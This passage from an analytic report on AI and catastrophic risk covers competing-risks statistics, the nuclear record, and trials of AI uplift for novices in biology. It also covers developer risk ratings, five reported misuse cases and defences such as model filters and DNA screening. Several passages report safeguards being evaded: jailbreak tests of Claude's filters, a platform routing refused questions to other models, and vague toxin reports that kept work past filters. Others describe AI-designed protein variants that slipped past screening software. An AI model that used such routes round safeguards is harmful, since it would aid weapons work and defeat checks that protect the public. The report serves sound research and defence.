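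Health researchers face the same difficulty. *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer* notes that age-adjusted cancer mortality in the United States hardly changed between the early 1970s and 2000, while deaths from cardiovascular disease fell sharply. If the people saved from heart disease were unusually prone to cancer, their survival would have raised cancer mortality and hidden progress in treating it. The many people who concluded that the country's campaign against cancer had failed may therefore have been wrong. To allow for this, the study calculates bounds on the progress made against cancer. An AI system that prevented nuclear wars could likewise make biological defences look worse, if the worlds it saved were the ones most exposed to engineered pathogens.

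### What extra assumptions can add

An analyst needs to add information about how the dates of the two catastrophes depend on each other to get a single answer. The usual tool is a copula, a formula that combines the separate probabilities of escaping each catastrophe into the probability of escaping both. The Clayton copula, for example, has one parameter, which sets the strength of the dependence and corresponds to a correlation measure called Kendall's tau. Tau is 0 when the dates are independent and 1 when worlds with an early date for one catastrophe always have an early date for the other. The table applies Clayton copulas to the 100 worlds without AI, treating the two hazards as equal.

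| Kendall's tau between the two dates | Net risk of a biological catastrophe |
|---|---|
| −1 | 20% |
| 0 (independent) | 22.5% |
| 0.2 | 23.8% |
| 0.5 | 27.2% |
| 0.8 | 34.7% |
| 1 | 40% |

If we assume that dependence is at most moderate, with tau between 0 and 0.5, the range narrows from 20 points to about five, but that assumption has to come from outside the data. Schwarz and colleagues show that choosing a family of copulas can be enough to identify its parameter, but their results require knowing the marginal distribution of at least one of the dates, and nobody knows those distributions for catastrophes.

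*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) shows that the result of Cox and Tsiatis no longer holds when the data include variables that affect the hazards in certain restricted ways, for instance by multiplying a hazard by the same factor at all times. More recent work relies on exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that a variable affects one hazard but not the other.

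For example, suppose some worlds screen orders for synthetic DNA, which affects only the biological hazard, and some have a crisis hotline between nuclear powers, which affects only the nuclear one. Of the worlds with neither measure, 60% survive, and either measure alone raises this to 70%. If the hazards are independent, each measure multiplies survival by 7/6, so 82% of the worlds with both should survive. If the hazards are instead linked by a Clayton copula with a tau of 0.5, 88% should survive. When the same worlds are prone to both catastrophes, a world protected from one often suffers the other, so the two measures together save more worlds than their separate results suggest. The dependence between the hazards can therefore be inferred from the survival rate in worlds with both measures.

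*Identifiability and estimation of the competing risks model under exclusion restrictions* (Hiabu, Lo and Wilke, 2023) proved this for continuous variables, using a broad class of copulas that includes Clayton's. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (Akhmedov, 2026) extended the result to yes-or-no variables like those in the example. It also showed that data can sometimes refute the assumptions, because the number of each type of catastrophe has to fit the same dependence as the survival rates do. If no value of the parameter fits, at least one assumption is wrong, but the test cannot identify whether it is the copula family, an exclusion restriction or the assumption that the dependence is the same in every group.

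*Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (Shih, Lo and Wilke, 2026) assumes no particular copula. It requires only two variables that affect one hazard but not the other. The data then identify only the ratio of the two variables' effects, because the unknown dependence between the hazards scales both effects equally and cancels out. Applied to catastrophes, the method might show that stricter DNA screening is three times as effective against biological catastrophe as tighter safeguards on AI models, but not how effective either is.

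Few variables seem likely to satisfy an exclusion restriction here. DNA screening probably has little effect on nuclear war, but export controls on AI chips could slow dangerous AI and also worsen relations between nuclear powers. The methods also need a lot of data. Hiabu and colleagues tested theirs on simulated samples of 100,000 cases each and warned that smaller samples give very noisy or biased results.

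### One world and no nuclear war since 1945

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since August 1945. If the yearly hazard were a constant p, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use would be (1 − p)^81, which is below 5% for any p above 3.6%. The 95% upper bound on a constant yearly hazard is therefore 3.6%. Starting the count in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and a two-sided nuclear war became possible, raises the bound to 3.8%.

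The record of 81 years without nuclear war does little to show which estimate of the annual risk is right. The chance of such a record is 44% if the risk is 1% a year, as Martin Hellman estimates, and 92% if it is 0.1%. The record therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about two, which is too little to change the mind of anyone with a firm opinion. Hellman's upper value of 3% fits less well, with a chance of 8%, but the record does not rule it out.

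The bound also holds only if the hazard stayed constant. If it varied, the record limits only the cumulative hazard over the whole period, to about 3.0. Most of that could have come from a few weeks of crisis in 1962, or the hazard could have been low for decades and be rising now. In either case, the average since 1945 would be a poor estimate of next year's hazard.

The historical record is almost useless for measuring AI's effect on the nuclear hazard. The roughly four years without nuclear war since OpenAI released ChatGPT give a 95% upper bound of 53% a year, which is too high to be informative. Suppose the hazard is 0.4% a year without AI and AI doubles it. Ruling out the doubled hazard at the same confidence level would take about 370 years without nuclear war, and both AI and the weapons would change in that time.

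We also have no world without AI to compare with ours. Comparing the years before and after 2022 would attribute to AI the effects of every other change in world politics since then. The same problems arise for biological catastrophe. They are worse for loss of control over AI, because each new generation of AI may carry a different hazard from the one before, so years of safe operation with weak systems are limited evidence about the safety of strong ones.

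### Does our survival bias the record?

Some researchers argue that even the evidence in the record is biased, since nobody would be alive to record the end of humanity. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates this with a volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. In 1,000 such worlds, humanity survives in the 500 with no eruption and in 50 of the 500 with one. Only 50 of these 550 worlds, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took that as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the eruption becomes deadlier, and the paper concludes that history is not a reliable guide to disasters certain to kill everyone.

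Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this ignores the evidence that survival itself provides. Suppose a world has survived 22 periods with two eruptions, a frequency of 1 in 11, and the true chance per period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Among worlds that survive, two eruptions in 22 periods are about 15 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2, which is the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues. But a world with such frequent eruptions would hardly ever last 22 periods, and surviving that long is about 79,000 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11. Together, these favour 1 in 11 by about 5,000 to one. With a long enough record, the observed frequency is a good estimate of the true chance.

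Thomas supports this with a thought experiment. A Martian, safe from Earth's volcanoes, studies Earth's history and sees 22 periods with two eruptions and no extinction. She can use this to estimate the chance of an eruption. A human historian has the same evidence, except for knowing that they are the human and not the Martian, which has no bearing on volcanoes. The human can therefore make the same estimate, even though they could never have observed an extinction. Thomas expects some philosophers to object that a person's own existence is evidence about how many people there are, which would complicate the comparison.

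People have made the same argument about the Cold War, claiming that its peaceful end is no evidence of safety because we would not be here otherwise. The forum post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* considers a universe with 100 worlds at low risk of nuclear war and 100 at high risk. Most people who remember a peaceful Cold War would live in the low-risk worlds, so the memory is evidence of low risk. The post's author argues that the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that people should reason as if they were chosen at random from everyone who exists, also leads to this conclusion.

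Thomas has the better argument. But even if Ćirković and colleagues were right, the bias for nuclear war would be small, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them. By their formula, if humanity had a 90% chance of surviving a nuclear war, the record would understate the probability of such a war by a factor of at most 1.11. The nuclear record's main weakness is that it covers only 81 years. Records are much longer for the natural hazards that Ćirković and colleagues focus on, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Thomas notes that humanity would be about a million times more likely to survive 200,000 years at an extinction rate of 1 in 100 million a year than at 7 in 100,000.

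### What can be measured, bounded or only judged

Data on near misses can make up for the shortage of nuclear wars only if someone can judge how close each incident came to war. Suppose historians identify 60 incidents since 1945 that might have led to nuclear war, or 0.74 a year. Since none of them did, the 95% upper bound on the chance that such an incident leads to war is 4.9%. Multiplying this by the rate of incidents gives an upper bound of 3.6% a year, the same as the bound from counting years without nuclear war.

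Counts of serious false alarms are more useful for measuring change. If AI halved the number of these alarms, and each remaining one was as likely as before to start a war, AI would have halved the part of the nuclear hazard that comes from them. The second condition is doubtful, because officials who trust an automated warning, or have less time to check it, might be more likely to act on a false one.

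Researchers can run controlled experiments on smaller tasks, though not on the whole world. They can randomly give some volunteers an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well each group does on a laboratory task. This comparison measures the total effect of AI on performance in that task, which researchers call uplift. To estimate how much uplift changes the yearly hazard, they also need to know how many people would attempt an attack and what obstacles those people would still face. For this, they mostly have to ask experts.

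| Quantity | Status | Source of the figure, or reason it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on a defined task | Measurable | Randomised trials with an internet-only group |
| Share of dangerous DNA orders that screening misses | Measurable | Test orders whose contents the testers know |
| False alarms from a warning system | Measurable | Operating logs and exercises, where governments share them |
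| Rate of recorded near misses | Measurable | Archives, though secrecy makes the count too low |
| Average yearly hazard of nuclear war since 1945 | Bounded | Below about 3.6%, if constant |
| Chance that a near miss becomes a war | Bounded | Below about 5%, if there were 60 and all were alike |
| Net risk of one catastrophe | Bounded | Between its own incidence and the risk of any catastrophe, given estimates of both |
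| AI's controlled direct effect on one catastrophe | Bounded | The range often includes zero, even with perfect data on first catastrophes |
| Number of people who would attempt a biological attack | Judgement | Few past cases, and intentions are hard to observe |
| Strength of dependence between the hazards | Judgement | First catastrophes cannot reveal it without further assumptions |
| AI's multipliers for the biological and nuclear hazards | Judgement | Measured steps cover only part of the path to a catastrophe |
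| Hazard from loss of control of AI | Judgement | No such catastrophe on record, and the systems keep changing |

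## AI help for people seeking biological weapons

Experiments can measure uplift, or how much a model helps people with a defined task, which is true of few other parts of the biological hazard. But an attacker has to complete many tasks, and a model that helps with one may be useless for the next.

### The barriers between intent and an epidemic

Someone who wants to cause an epidemic needs the knowledge to plan the work, materials and equipment (some of which suppliers sell only to customers they have checked), and the laboratory skill to carry out the plan. They must also produce enough of the pathogen and deliver it. These last two barriers matter less for a contagious pathogen than for a toxin, because an epidemic grows by itself.

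AI most directly lowers the knowledge barrier. A model can explain research papers, draft plans, analyse data and suggest why an experiment failed. It can advise on laboratory technique but can't do the physical work or supply materials. There is little public evidence on large-scale production and delivery, probably because researchers are reluctant to test those steps or publish the results.

The help a model gives also depends on who uses it. A novice lacks almost everything, while a trained team already has a laboratory and skilled staff. The team may still save time, or use the model in place of a specialist it cannot recruit.

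An attacker has to pass every barrier, so help with one barrier matters only to the extent that it was stopping people. Suppose half of all groups that try can make a sound plan, and one in fifty of those gets past all the other barriers, so that one group in a hundred succeeds. An AI that gave every group a perfect plan would raise this to two in a hundred, and no AI could raise it further by helping with planning alone.

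### A trial at the laboratory bench

The best evidence on novices in a laboratory comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 volunteers with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. They worked on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-six could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

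The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or written procedure. They were given a goal for each task, and had to work out the method and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core workflow was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

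With only nine successes, the trial had little power to detect a moderate benefit. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and had recruited enough people to detect a difference of that size. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to a rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

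Results for the separate tasks suggest some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation of the data, but the researchers devised this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

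Even a much larger effect may not raise the danger proportionally. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

The trial's models are also old now. Most of the work relied on systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last five days. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and nobody seems to have published a bench trial of similar size with the models of 2026. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies to novices using mid-2025 chatbots, and the effect of later systems could exceed it.

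### Novices at a computer

The same generation of models helped novices far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, but had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The researchers randomly assigned each of these 47 to one of the two conditions.

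After adjustment for differences between people and questions, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's best-known figure, 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, although the abstract presents it as a ratio of accuracy. The ratio of accuracy is closer to 3.5.

One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Respondents must pick out every correct statement from a list. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to a post on the Active Site trial by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

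The table compares results from the two studies. The bench rows give the share of people who succeeded, and the computer rows give average scores.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench: core workflow | 6.6% | 5.2% | not tested |
| Bench: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | not tested |
| Computer: Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Computer: Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
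| Computer: coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | not reported |
| Computer: long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | not reported |

Some of these gaps are less impressive than they look. On a virology question with four statements, someone who tossed a coin for each would get full marks about 6% of the time, and less often on longer lists. The novices with only internet access scored 5.1%, so they may have been close to guessing, and a baseline near zero can easily produce a large ratio. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

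AI made no clear difference only on the design problem in the last row. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper describing the method, and suspect this left AI with little to add. If so, much of AI's value to a novice may come from finding the right source. The researchers also left out part of the instructions for this problem by mistake, so the result is weak evidence either way.

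Models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, models scored 49.2% alone, while novices using them scored 25.3%. Uplift could rise even without more capable models, as people learn to use these systems or as AI agents take over more of the work.

### Why the results diverge

Questions on a written test are already well formed, usually in an expert's vocabulary. A novice in the lab has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and then judge whether the answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues think this difference explains part of the gap. Their volunteers sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, and those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

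The models also made mistakes that novices could not catch. In the DNA task, they often produced wrong sequences or recommended the wrong supplies. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI lost confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show techniques that are hard to describe in text.

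Errors also accumulate over the steps of an experiment, whereas test answers are marked separately. Someone who performs each of 20 steps correctly 90% of the time will complete all 20 on only 12% of attempts. At 97% per step, they will succeed on 54%. A model that makes each step slightly more reliable could greatly raise the completion rate, which is another reason not to assume that the trial's small effect will stay small.

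Newer models still have trouble with practical laboratory reasoning. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is a written test, but it is based on 149 changes that scientists made to published procedures during real experiments. Nine models were asked to work out suitable changes themselves. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%.

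### Is inexperience a barrier?

People often count on a lack of "tacit knowledge" to keep amateurs from making biological weapons. Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to write down or teach, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Zhang and colleagues cite *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, for the view that the need for tacit knowledge and specialised expertise has historically been one of the most important obstacles.

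Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, dispute this in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the term “tacit knowledge” combines skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor, or weeks without one. Learning to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Only the ability to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. Jia and colleagues accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier, but maintain that the simplest route to misuse does not require it.

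Those who argue that ordinary biology skills are common point to the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022, and to the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in engineering biology each year. Teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

Sceptics can respond by citing the Active Site trial, in which 144 of 153 participants failed to complete the core workflow despite having a stocked laboratory and unlimited attempts. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials, set up the laboratory and connect the separate steps, which the trial left out. University students learn from teachers in working laboratories, so the number of degrees is weak evidence of what people can learn alone.

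This reply has some merit, but the trial gave participants at most 156 hours of lab time, or about four working weeks. Most of the learning times Jia and colleagues list are longer than that, and someone with a year to practise might do much better.

Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard, because it depends on sterile technique and visual judgement that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Far fewer people than expected succeeded at assembling DNA and producing a virus. Success in the DNA task depended heavily on choosing the right fragments and supplies, which takes knowledge and planning as much as manual skill. The trial therefore supports SecureBio's position on manual skill, but it also supports the sceptics' view that the whole process is difficult.

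The claim about the simplest route is harder to judge. Nobody can test it in public without describing the route, so outsiders have to rely on the word of people with relevant experience. Jia and colleagues say SecureBio's scientists have about 60 years of such experience combined.

AI increases the biological hazard most where it removes a strong barrier. If basic skills are easy to learn, the hazard without AI is already higher than sceptics believe, and AI's help with those skills raises it very little proportionally. If the skills are hard to learn and a chatbot cannot teach them, the proportional increase is also small. For novices, the strong barriers that AI is most likely to remove are planning and diagnosing errors. Mid-2025 models were unreliable at both, but later models may not be.

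### Trained teams and the developers' ratings

People with some training may gain more from AI than complete beginners do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. The Active Site trial could not settle this, because nearly all its participants were beginners. Nobody seems to have run a similar laboratory trial with trained biologists, so most evidence about them comes from AI developers.

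Developers rate their own models by the kind of attacker those models might help. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach the high-risk level in its safety framework. OpenAI was concerned that such models would help people with little scientific expertise.

Anthropic treats known and novel weapons as separate threats. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first threat involves individuals or small groups with limited resources who use AI to obtain chemical or biological weapons. The second involves better-resourced groups, including teams with expert backing, that create something new and cause far more damage than COVID-19. For each threat, Anthropic has a threshold of model capability:

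| Category | What a model at this level could do | Anthropic's verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | Reached |
| CB-2 | In effect replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons | Not reached, with some uncertainty |

Anthropic's CB-1 verdict is compatible with the Active Site trial, in which AI produced no clear benefit, because the verdict concerned a model more than a year newer and a user with some technical background. Anthropic was also judging what the model could do, and a developer deciding on safeguards has reason to act before anyone has demonstrated the danger in a laboratory.

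During 2026, Anthropic became less confident that its models could not help develop novel weapons. In February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups develop them. Later that year, it thought that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could give such groups significant help, and called its verdict on CB-2 much less clear than for earlier models.

These ratings may not be comparable over time, because Anthropic changed the threshold for novel weapons in its *Risk Report* for August 2026. That report also disclosed a lapse in safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on those 133 million chats, which took place between May 2025 and April 2026.

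In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which it also judged to fall short of CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which people used the model on one of two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 believed they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it. Their estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 had been 8.4 days.

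Even so, no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited only loosely relevant papers and overestimated the novelty of small changes to existing work. It seems to have been very useful for reading and computation but poor at judging which ideas were worth pursuing, and that judgement is a large part of what a rare expert contributes.

The estimates of time saved rest on opinions about what people could have done without the model, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross the threshold, but wants to know what result would have counted as crossing it. He also doubts that such exercises would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

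### Five cases of actual use

Tests can show what a model makes possible, but not whether anyone uses it that way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives some of the first public evidence on actual use. It describes five biology cases from December 2025 to August 2026, without naming the countries or institutions involved. Anthropic knows of no company that had published such evidence before.

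All five cases involved working scientists, or services that sold them access to Anthropic's models, in places where Anthropic does not offer them. In the first case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military research institute, would have made a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Its developer later programmed it to send other companies' models the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

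In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models limited the researcher to weak ones, and Anthropic judged most of the help clerical. A customer of a different reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. That project aimed to weaken a virus, but its findings could also help someone trying to strengthen one.

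The remaining two cases concerned toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One researcher built a system for designing venom-based molecules, whose stated goals included painkillers. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's filters let most of this work through because they are meant to stop novices from making known weapons.

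Anthropic does not claim that any of these people meant harm. Each project had a plausible medical or scientific purpose, and concealment is weak evidence of harmful intent, since the users had to hide their location to get access. Even the scientists' own beliefs might not reveal what their work was for. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

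It is also unclear how much difference AI made to the outcome. Writing a grant application in an hour instead of several weeks saves a scientist time, but it does not show that an experiment would have failed without AI. None of the five cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

Five cases in nine months also don't establish how often misuse occurs. Anthropic chose its examples because they were notable rather than typical, and nobody knows how many similar projects its investigators missed. A better filter would raise the number of detected cases even if misuse stayed the same. If people switch to another company's model, as the first platform's customers could, Anthropic can no longer see what they do.

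Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts. This is closer to a count, but most of the efforts were ordinary civilian science, and Anthropic does not say how many raised concern. The search covered only institutions that Anthropic could identify, so it provides no estimate for lone attackers or small groups.

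## AI in defence against biological attack

The abilities that make AI useful to an attacker can also help people prevent or contain an attack. AI developers can block dangerous requests, DNA suppliers can check their orders, health agencies can notice outbreaks sooner, and laboratories can design vaccines and drugs faster. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that these uses deserve at least as much attention as the threat.

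### Preventing outbreaks and limiting them

Refusals by AI models and checks on DNA orders work before anyone releases a pathogen, so they can lower the hazard of an outbreak. Early detection and vaccines work after a release, so they may save a great many lives without preventing the outbreak itself.

Whether these later defences lower the biological hazard depends on how severe an event must be to count. Suppose human-caused outbreaks have a hazard of 1% a year, and one in twenty kills a tenth of humanity. The hazard of a catastrophe that severe is then 0.05% a year. Vaccines that cut the proportion to one in forty would halve that hazard to 0.025%. AI that made those vaccines possible would have a hazard multiplier of 0.5 for such catastrophes and 1 for outbreaks in general.

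Good preparation might also discourage attacks. If attackers expect doctors to contain an epidemic quickly, some may not start one. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) builds a national strategy around this idea, and *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report that also treats preparedness as a deterrent. Deterrence would lower the hazard of deliberate release but not of laboratory accidents, and the size of the effect is a guess.

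### Safeguards in AI models

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Some also add filters, separate models that scan the user's messages and the main model's replies and stop an exchange that looks like weapons work. Staff can then review the account and ban its owner.

A filter can use only the text of a request, and a vaccine researcher may ask the same question as an attacker. Filters therefore block useful science if they are strict and let dangerous work through if they are lenient. Filters aimed at novices can also miss experts, as happened with the toxin research described in the last section.

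In a test Anthropic published in early 2025, filters cut the success rate of 10,000 attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. In a public challenge that followed, four people still got past every level. Such tests measure how well a filter resists known methods of attack, but people keep inventing new ones.

A developer can also limit who can use a capability. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, which is an early step in making many drugs. Owens reports that the company does not offer protein design and other research biology for general use in its most capable model. This keeps the capability from most attackers, but also from scientists without special access.

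Most of these safeguards are voluntary. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* warns that competition could weaken them, and notes that the United States has no comprehensive law requiring outside audits or a review before release.

### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards are much weaker for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone with a copy can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, or run it on their own computers, where no company can filter or monitor the conversation. If the model turns out to be dangerous, its developer cannot recall it.

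Safeguards on a closed model only delay an attacker who is willing to wait for an open model of the same ability. If open models are a year behind, the safeguards delay the attacker by a year. That delay does little good unless governments and companies use it to build other defences.

Specialised biology tools raise the same problem. Steph Guerra, the RAND report's lead author, told Owens that open tools and data from universities are more worrying than those of drug companies, which already restrict access. Guerra suggests letting only legitimate scientists use the datasets that are easiest to misuse. A model that wasn't trained on such data would be harder to use for making a weapon, even after someone removed its refusals. But open data has helped biologists make discoveries for decades, and restrictions would slow some of that work.

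### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, and some of it could help a buyer make a pathogen without a sample. Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare each sequence with a database. As *Beyond sequence similarity* explains, the software flags an order if its closest match is a known sequence of concern, and otherwise clears it. Staff then check whether the customer has a good reason to want a flagged sequence.

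This method flags some harmless sequences because they come from regulated organisms, and it can miss a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing in the database. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* notes that false alarms require expensive human review. Most suppliers belong to a consortium whose members promise to screen, but membership is voluntary. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* examines whether AI could help with customer checks, and calls cost a major barrier to wider adoption. It cites an estimate of £0.95 per gene-length order for these checks, which is small for one order but adds up for a supplier whose competitors pay nothing.

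AI could also make screening software less effective. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and AI design tools can propose new sequences that might fold into a similar shape. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether screening software would recognise such sequences. The team, led by researchers at Microsoft, used open-source tools to generate about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs.

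The four programs caught nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. One missed more than 75% of them, according to a *Science* news report reposted by Event Frontier. Others did much better, and press coverage quoted in Schneier's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* describes huge differences between the programs. After a software fix, they missed about 3%, according to *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* in Science News.

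| | Variants missed |
|---|---|
| Before the fix, one of the four programs | more than 75% |
| After the fix, the programs overall | about 3% |

The improvement is real but smaller than the difference between these two figures, because the first is for a single weak program and the second is for the group. Wittmann and colleagues also emphasise the gain for the variants that matter most, those likely to keep their original function.

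The test took place only on computers. Many of the variants would probably not work as proteins, so the share of usable weapons that the software missed is unknown. That share could be well below 3%, or above 3% if the variants it missed are unusually good designs.

In a partly reassuring follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested the repaired programs on short pieces of the variants. Two of the four programs reliably recognised variants from pieces only 50 nucleotides (DNA letters) long, and upgrades improved the other two. They also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins suggesting that current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and escapes detection by the repaired programs.

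This protection could weaken as design tools improve, because the software still looks for resemblance to known threats. Software that predicted what a sequence does would avoid this weakness, but Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues say none is ready for use. It is unclear whether such prediction is possible for very short sequences.

Another idea is to mark AI designs so that suppliers can recognise them. Google DeepMind has built a prototype, SynthID Bio, which hides a watermark in a protein design without harming its function, according to *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative. A watermark could help suppliers trace designs made with participating tools, but not designs from an open tool that leaves it out.

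### What the law requires

The United States has only recently begun to add verification to its screening rules. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that required federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen orders. A presidential order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, and takes full effect in October 2027.

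NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and the suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, verify their customers and report flagged orders. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines will have to refuse any job that approved software has not cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

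The policy binds only people and organisations that take federal research money. A supplier with both public and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. This gap matters because a would-be attacker is unlikely to be using federal money and so would not be required to buy from a supplier that screens.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article based on *Science*'s reporting, collects other criticisms. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but points out that it exempts the shortest sequences and that buyers can divide their orders among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the new rules don't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University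 calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do the job.

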